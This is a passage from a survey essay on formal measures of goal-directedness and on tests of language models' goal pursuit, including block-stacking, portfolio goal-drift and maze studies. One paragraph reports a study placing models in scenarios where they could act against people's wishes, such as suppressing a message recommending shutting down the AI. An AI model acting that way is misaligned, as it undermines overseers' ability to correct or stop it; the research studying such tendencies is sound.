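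The same post replaces the count of outcomes with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing. The score depends heavily on this default. If the default treats all heights as equally likely, a stone on the ground scores many bits. If it includes gravity, the stone was going to fall anyway and scores 0, which seems right. But a thermostat also obeys the laws of physics, and it would score 0 too if the default included its wiring. To score the stone 0 but not the thermostat, the default has to include gravity and exclude the thermostat, so someone must first decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin. In the comments, one reader objected that if you knew everything, nothing would be an optimizer. Another replied that the score was always meant to be relative to an observer's expectations, which is close to Dennett's view of the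 intentional stance.

Yudkowsky treats the score as a measure of surprise, and says that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence that some optimizer produced it. A reader of the essay qualified this claim. If we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is with an optimizer and without one, and the score covers only part of this comparison.

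The score also doesn't reflect how difficult the outcome was to bring about. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far higher but is no harder. The score also uses only the ranking of outcomes, so achieving the second-best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. The post tries to account for this by calculating the share of the default expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. But adding a terrible outcome that never happens to the list can then push the score towards zero.

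All of this assumes that we know the system's preferences. Any string of 30 coin tosses is the best possible outcome for a mind that wanted exactly that string, which brings back the triviality problem. Yudkowsky answers that we should ascribe a goal only when stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is shortens the description of what happens next by more than the length of that statement. There should also be no better description that leaves the mind out. For example, if a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to land heads doesn't shorten the description of its tosses.

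### Subtracting the cost of the goal

Vanessa Kosoy makes this accounting precise in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the outline of a programme to build a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She hopes that such a theory will let researchers prove that an AI design is safe under stated assumptions. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which gives simpler hypotheses about its environment more weight and maximises expected utility. Real systems are not ideal, so the theory also needs a way to recognise which of them are agents and what they want. For this, Kosoy proposes the algorithmic descriptive agency measure (ADAM). One version of it is

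g′(π) = sup over U, M of [ log ( 1 / Pr_π′∼ξ ( E[U | π′, ζ_M] ≥ E[U | π, ζ_M] ) ) − K(U, M) ]

Here π is the system's policy and U is a utility function that some program can compute. M is a universal Turing machine, in effect a programming language, and it determines ζ_M, a simplicity prior over environments that represents the system's beliefs. The inequality compares the expected utility of π with that of π′, a policy drawn from a simplicity prior ξ. The logarithm measures how improbable it is that π′ would do at least as well as π. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal and the beliefs, and "sup" means that we ascribe whichever goal and beliefs give the highest score.

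Now consider the toy robot again. Suppose, for illustration, that the program "always go right" is 3 bits long. A policy drawn from the simplicity prior then has at least about a 1 in 8 chance of reaching the charger, so getting there is worth at most about 3 bits, compared with 10 when every sequence was equally likely. We still have to subtract the length of the goal, and "finish as far right as possible" is hardly any shorter than "always go right", so almost nothing is left. An irregular sequence of lefts and rights would be worth about 10 bits before the subtraction, but a goal that rewarded only that sequence would itself take about 10 bits to state. A policy scores highly only if its goal is easy to state and hard to achieve. (Description lengths also vary by a constant from one programming language to another, so scores as small as these mean little in practice.)

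Kosoy slightly prefers a version that uses the length of the shortest program that does as well, in place of the improbability:

g(π) = sup over U, M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ], with the minimum over policies π′ for which E[U | π′, ζ_M] ≥ E[U | π, ζ_M]

If a program can carry out the policy, this score cannot exceed the policy's description length by more than a constant. Kosoy therefore interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

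One reader pointed out that a program that finds good actions by brute force can be very short. It needs only a statement of the goal, a search routine of fixed length and a number saying how far to search, and a short expression can name an enormous number. Subtracting the length of the goal therefore leaves a low score, although hardly any program would pursue the goal more effectively. A short general-purpose planner caused a similar difficulty for Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. Kosoy replied that she knew of the problem and regards this version as a toy model, and that a realistic one would also count computation. One way to do so is to add the logarithm of the running time to the description length, so that searching through 2ⁿ candidates adds about as much as storing n bits. AlphaGo's policy network could then score highly, since there may be no program that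 is both short and fast and plays Go that well.

Nobody can compute either version as it stands. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, and the expected utilities are averages over all computable environments. The score also might not identify a unique goal. Kosoy conjectured that if two utility functions have the same ideal policy, they must agree locally, up to a change of scale, but her readers found counterexamples. For instance, one can change the utility of everything that follows a move the agent never makes without changing the agent's behavior. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was false as stated, though she thinks a weaker form might hold.

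### Utility as code length

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) goes further and expresses utility itself in bits. The derivation uses a standard fact about efficient codes: an outcome with probability p gets a codeword −log₂ p bits long, so more probable outcomes have shorter codewords. Given a utility function u over a finite set of outcomes, we can invent a probability distribution in which better outcomes are more probable:

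P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u over all outcomes

The codeword for x then has length −log₂ P(x) = log₂ Z − u(x). For utilities of 0, −1 and −2, Z = 1 + ½ + ¼ = 7/4 and log₂ Z = 0.81.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 4/7 | 0.81 |
| Middle | −1 | 2/7 | 1.81 |
| Worst | −2 | 1/7 | 2.81 |

Each code length is 0.81 minus the utility, so the expected code length of any gamble is 0.81 minus its expected utility. For example, the middle outcome for certain and a fair coin toss between the best and the worst both have an expected utility of −1 and an expected code length of 1.81 bits. Maximising expected utility therefore minimises expected code length. Wentworth illustrates this with a code that gives worlds containing a house shorter descriptions than worlds containing only a pile of timber, so building the house shortens the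 description of the world.

Wentworth also splits the expected code length into the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how random they are, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far their actual distribution is from the invented one. An agent that cannot change the entropy can only shorten the expected code length by bringing the actual distribution closer to the invented one. If it can remove the randomness, it will aim for the best outcome every time instead. In the example, getting the best outcome every time gives an expected code length of 0.81 bits, compared with 1.38 bits for matching the invented distribution exactly.

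This equivalence between two ways of stating a preference doesn't measure how strongly a system pursues anything. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains why the bits cannot serve as a score. Doubling every utility leaves the preferences unchanged, but the code lengths in the table become 0.39, 2.39 and 4.39 bits, so moving from the worst outcome to the best saves 4 bits instead of 2. Something other than the preferences would have to set the number of bits per unit of utility. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, had already connected the two by expressing the resources a decision-maker uses to find a good action in terms of information. The amount of utility an agent would give up to save one bit of deliberation could perhaps set the rate, but measuring it would require knowing what resources the agent uses to deliberate as well as what it chooses.

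Wentworth wants to use the equivalence as a basis for *selection theorems*, results about what kinds of system tend to emerge when training or evolution selects for performance. He hopes to show that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a process that searches for actions. He suspects that a system whose output is the same in every environment can shorten the description of the world only so far, and that going further requires something like knowledge. Flint's valley illustrates the difference. The ball on its own stops at a barrier, but the robot can get it past because it detects the barrier and responds. Such a theorem would connect behaviour with internal structure, which none of the scores does. Wentworth had not proved it when another researcher, Thomas Kwa, offered $5,000 in the comments on the post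 for a precise statement and proof.

### Free energy and empowerment

Wentworth guessed that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already said much the same thing. Friston's free energy principle describes living things as acting to keep their observations close to what they expect, and it represents preferences as expectations. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues give an agent the prior belief that its actions will minimise the KL divergence between the states it desires and the states it can attain. An animal that needs a body temperature of 37 °C "expects" to have one, and moves into the shade when it gets too hot. Later versions add a term for the value of information about the agent's surroundings. Without that term, the agent minimises Wentworth's expected code length. The usual objection is that the principle fits almost any system that persists. Such a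 system stays within a limited range of states, so an observer can always write down a distribution in which those states are probable and call it the system's expectations. A stone lying on the ground fits as well as the animal does. Without an independent way to establish what a system expects, this is the triviality problem again, with probabilities in place of utilities.

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, can be measured without ascribing a goal to the system. It is the channel capacity from a system's actions to its later state, meaning the most information that its choice of action could carry into that state. Suppose a robot on a grid can move one square north, south, east or west. In the open, its four actions lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the actions run into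 walls and leave it in place, so it can end up in only three squares and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Over two moves in the open, it can reach nine squares, which gives log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Empowerment measures how much control a system has over its future, however it uses that control. The robot in the open has 2 bits of empowerment whether it is heading for its charger or moving at random, so empowerment is closer to a measure of capability than of goal-directedness.

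## Tests on language models and the case against a single measure

MEG can't tell weak pursuit of a goal from limited ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to solve this by testing a model's abilities separately. Their score, capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), compares how well the model does with how well it could do if it used those abilities fully:

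GD = (actual return − random return) / (return its abilities allow − random return)

The return is the total reward from a task, and the random return is what a system would get by acting at random. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give a tower of 15 cm on average, the model's measured abilities would allow 18 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its GD is (16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.5. A model that was worse at measuring blocks and could reach only 16.5 cm at best would score 1 for the same towers. A score of 0 means random performance, and a negative score means worse than random. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

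### Block-stacking tests

Everitt and colleagues put the models in a text-based world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. One reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, and the average of nine readings by about 0.3 cm. Repeated measurement therefore helps a model that is trying to build the tallest tower.

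To test how well a model could measure, the researchers asked it only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors over many runs. They then simulated a builder that makes the same errors. Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 7.5 cm high and the simulation draws errors of −0.2, −0.4 and +0.3 cm. The estimates are then 8.8, 7.6 and 7.8 cm, so the simulated builder stacks the first and third blocks and gets 16.5 cm, although the first and second would have reached 17 cm. The average height over 10,000 simulations is the return that the model's abilities allow. The other tasks work the same way but test more abilities.

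| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
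| Combined | Do the same, but measure the blocks first | All five |

In the plan-and-execute task, each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and the environment's replies had a 20% chance of including a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

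Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the two tasks that involved measuring, their scores were so close to 1 that the shortfall may be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build a tower than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built the wrong towers without doing so.

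GD often differed from success. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD on it, because they did about as well as their separate tests predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had lower GD because they were almost perfect at building specified towers when that was the only task, but did no better than the other models on the full task.

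The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. With some exceptions among the Gemini models, the order was also similar for how persistently a model rebuilt a fallen tower and how many readings it took when estimating a single height. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still worse than its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

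### Unable or unwilling

GD is accurate only if the separate tests of ability are, and those tests could be wrong in either direction. If a model also performs below its ability in the short tests, they underestimate that ability and GD comes out too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks demand less motivation than long ones, which is plausible but hard to check. If the full task needs an ability that none of the short tests covers, GD comes out too low.

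One such ability is coping with a long conversation. Everitt and colleagues tested this in the Gemini models by giving them the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so conversation length can't be the whole explanation, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. But in this test the experimenters told the models when to measure each block. In the full task, the models had to notice for themselves that one reading was not enough, and none of the short tests measures that ability. The Gemini 1.5 Pro run suggests that a model can notice the problem and carry on anyway, but one run doesn't show how common this is.

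Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, describe a similar case. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution in over 90% of attempts, and used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack a capability, which they call environmental curiosity. Someone applying Everitt and colleagues' definition could equally say that the agents had the capability to run the command and did not use it. (Some agents may also have regarded the command as cheating.)

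Training may also give a model goals that compete with the one in its instructions. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) points out that developers typically optimise agents to finish tasks in few interactions, which discourages exploration. A model that takes one reading per block may be pursuing speed effectively. Everitt and colleagues accept this and compare the model to a person who balances doing a task against saving energy. A low GD is therefore evidence of weak pursuit of the *stated* goal, but the model may still be strongly directed at something else.

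Newer models have replaced all eight of those in the experiment, and studies of their successors tend to measure related properties rather than GD itself. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that managed a simulated share portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, under pressure from news and messages to favour environmental goals. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models stuck to profit for 30 steps, whereas the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. But when newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction. In another version, the models recognised that the goal had changed and put new money into shares that suited the new goal, but failed to sell those that didn't. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the same models had recovered fully in other settings. GPT-5-mini followed its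 goal consistently only when the prompt explicitly included shares it already held in the budget, so some apparent lack of goal-directedness may be uncertainty about the goal.

Another way to separate ability from tendency is to make the questions so easy that ability hardly matters. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) do this in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* for traits such as risk aversion. A question might offer $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. A model with too much or too little risk aversion will miss the option with the highest average payoff, the 50% chance of $30. Each question therefore has a range of risk aversion that leads to the right answer, and the researchers infer a model's level from the questions it gets right. These levels predicted behaviour on new tasks, and combining them with measured abilities predicted it better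 than either did alone. The researchers did not measure goal-directedness, but their results support treating tendencies and abilities as separate quantities.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, come closer to Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system responds when its actions have different effects. They placed 23 models in 11 scenarios that offered a chance to act against people's wishes, for instance by suppressing a message that recommended shutting down the AI. They varied six strategic factors, such as whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything, and six non-strategic ones, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The two groups predicted misbehaviour about equally well. Strategic factors did not matter more in more capable models overall, although these models showed some sign of responding more to conflicts between their goals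 and people's. These results don't show that the models ignored consequences, because the non-strategic factors included direct instructions not to misbehave, which had a large effect, and Järviniemi and colleagues describe their division of the factors as a judgement call.

### Looking inside a model in a maze

A system that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not be trying to reach the exit, or it may be mistaken about where the exit is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart by looking at a model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a complete text map of each maze before every move.

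The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15×15 grids. Walls made a bigger difference than grid size. The model made no mistakes on open grids, but only 66.6% of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the problem and not to quirks of the layout. It also reached the goal every time when it had to fetch a key to open a door.

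In mazes that had a key but no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. A score for pursuing the exit would count these detours only as errors, although a second goal might explain the pattern.

To find out how the model represented the maze, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The probe got roughly 70 to 75% of squares right. It usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions but was poor at finding walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map decoded by the probe. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes in the real maze were optimal moves on this map. If the map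 reflects how the model represented the maze, more than half of its mistakes were sensible moves based on an inaccurate representation.

The map may not capture those beliefs accurately. Across the five grid sizes, an average of 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% in the real maze. If the model were acting on exactly the decoded map, the map should predict its moves better than the real maze does. An imprecise map will also make some mistakes look optimal by chance, especially on grids with few walls, where two moves are often equally good. Among the grids where the model made mistakes, the map explained the largest share of them, 88.4%, on those with the fewest walls.

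Arghal and colleagues also took activations from a maze in which the model or the goal was in a different place and inserted them while the model was processing the original maze. Doing this at a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs. Doing it at all layers at once did change the move, but this is close to giving the model a different maze. The probe therefore shows that the activations contain information about the goal's position, but not that the model uses this information in the form the probe extracts.

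In mazes where the model could see only its immediate surroundings, even the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking doubled back needlessly and headed for known dead ends. Arghal and colleagues left these mazes out of the main study because they could not tell whether the models lacked ability or goal-directedness.

### Whether there is a fact to measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Part of their argument is that a goal can be described at any level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and its behavior is consistent with all three. Experiments can narrow this down, for example by replacing the cheese with bread, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. The best reply is that a measure only needs to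 distinguish between goals when the difference matters for the prediction being made. The choice of goals then depends on the observer's purposes, as Rajcic and Søgaard say, but the resulting predictions are just as testable.

They also object that the calculations break down when several agents interact. If two mice are after the same cheese, the best move for the first depends on what the second will do, which depends on what it expects the first to do. Working out the best strategies can take time that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious problem for MEG because it compares a policy with others that pursue the goal. A researcher can avoid some of the difficulty by holding the second mouse's behaviour fixed and treating it as part of the first one's environment, but the score is then little help in predicting how the first mouse would fare against a rival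 that adapts.

Rajcic and Søgaard's third argument concerns attempts to find goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained a probe to identify a network's task from its weights. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can implement the same goal.

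This result is weaker than it looks, because a network's weights completely determine what it does. If the two tasks produce different behaviour, the difference must be somewhere in the weights, and the experiment shows only that these probes failed to find it. Arghal and colleagues had an easier problem because they read the activations of a single network as it processed different mazes. Their probe could learn where that network stores information, whereas separately trained networks may arrange the same computation differently. But finding the goal's position in the activations is not the same as finding a desire to reach it, so their success doesn't refute Rajcic and Søgaard either.

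A system might also have goals without storing them anywhere in particular. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism, a theory in the tradition of Dennett's intentional stance, to language models. On this theory, what ChatGPT wants depends on which desires best explain what it does, so failing to find a goal in its weights would not show that it has none. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

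### Boundaries and frames

Every score described so far requires someone to decide where the system ends. *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains why this is difficult. Someone playing a video game sits outside the game and affects it only through the controller. Theories of ideal agents, such as AIXI, usually assume a similar separation, but a real agent is part of the world it acts on, with no controller to mark the boundary. It also has trouble reasoning about what would happen if it acted differently, because its own workings determine what it will do. This is less of a problem for an outside experimenter, who can replace the system's action with another and watch the result, but the experimenter still has to decide which events count as the system's actions.

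*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends this to all the conditions for being an agent. It takes four from earlier work: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that each depends on a choice by the observer. A person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° can count as having the goal of setting it to 20°. A fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule. They call a full set of such choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

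A goal-directedness (GD) score can depend on what counts as part of the system. Suppose an engineer adds a short program that reminds a language model to measure every block ten times. The system has become more goal-directed if the program counts as part of it, but if the program counts as part of the environment, the model is unchanged and its task is easier.

A measure that is relative to a frame can still be useful. Speed is relative to a frame, and physicists measure it precisely. Everitt and colleagues drew the boundary in the same place for all eight models, so their scores can be compared within that frame. But physics has rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has found such rules for agency. Without them, one can't compare a GD score for a bare model with one for a model plus its tools on the same scale. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose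 frames by how well they explain or predict behaviour, which leads back to the prediction tests that Dennett inspired.

### One property or several

Even within a fixed frame, a single score may combine things that vary independently. Richard Ngo, in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), breaks goal-directed agency down into six traits, each a matter of degree:

- self-awareness, or understanding that one is part of the world and affects it
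- planning
- consequentialism, or choosing plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are distant in space or time
- coherence, or acting as a unified whole
- flexibility

A chess program plans well but cares about nothing beyond the board, so it would rank high on planning and very low on scale.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), also describes agency as a profile instead of a single quantity. Its dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Since goal-directedness is just one of these, Dung's account counts against a single measure of *agency* but leaves room for a single measure of goal-directedness. Ngo's list is a more direct challenge to a single measure of goal-directedness.

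The similar rankings in Everitt and colleagues' experiment are evidence that a model's tendency to use its abilities carries over between similar tasks. All four tasks involved stacking a few blocks and shared most of their subtasks, and none tested self-awareness or concern for the distant future. Everitt and colleagues themselves say that establishing a general property would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. The rankings also don't refute Ngo. Separate traits could have put the models in a different order on each task, but distinct traits can also tend to rise together, as height and weight do in people.

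Some later evidence points the other way. When Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in the system prompt and a conflicting one in a user message, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more reliably than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini. Yet it was among the models that drifted from their goal when they took over from GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted that drift better but usually followed the user message in the first test. The first test may measure which goal a model adopts and the second how firmly it keeps one, a distinction that a single number would hide.

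A single number also can't show how a system falls short. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) defines error-incoherence as the proportion of a model's error that comes from inconsistency rather than steady bias. Suppose two models could each build an 18 cm tower, and random choices would give 15 cm. The first always builds 16.5 cm, and the second builds 18 cm half the time and 15 cm the other half. Both have a GD of 0.5. With squared error, the first has a squared bias of 1.5² = 2.25 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has the same squared bias and a variance of 2.25, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. The first behaves like a system with a slightly different goal, while the second behaves like one that pursues the right goal only some of the time.

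*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) goes furthest towards replacing one score with many. It surveys measures for five dimensions of agents and divides one of them, goal-directed behaviour, into intentionality, the complexity of goals, their execution, and resilience to disruption. One scheme it includes for intentionality has separate ratings from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, initiative, persistence and coherence. Such a profile could distinguish the two tower-builders, but it doesn't remove the problem that GD was meant to solve. One measure of execution is the percentage of tasks an agent completes, and a weak model that tries hard can get the same percentage as a strong one that hardly tries.
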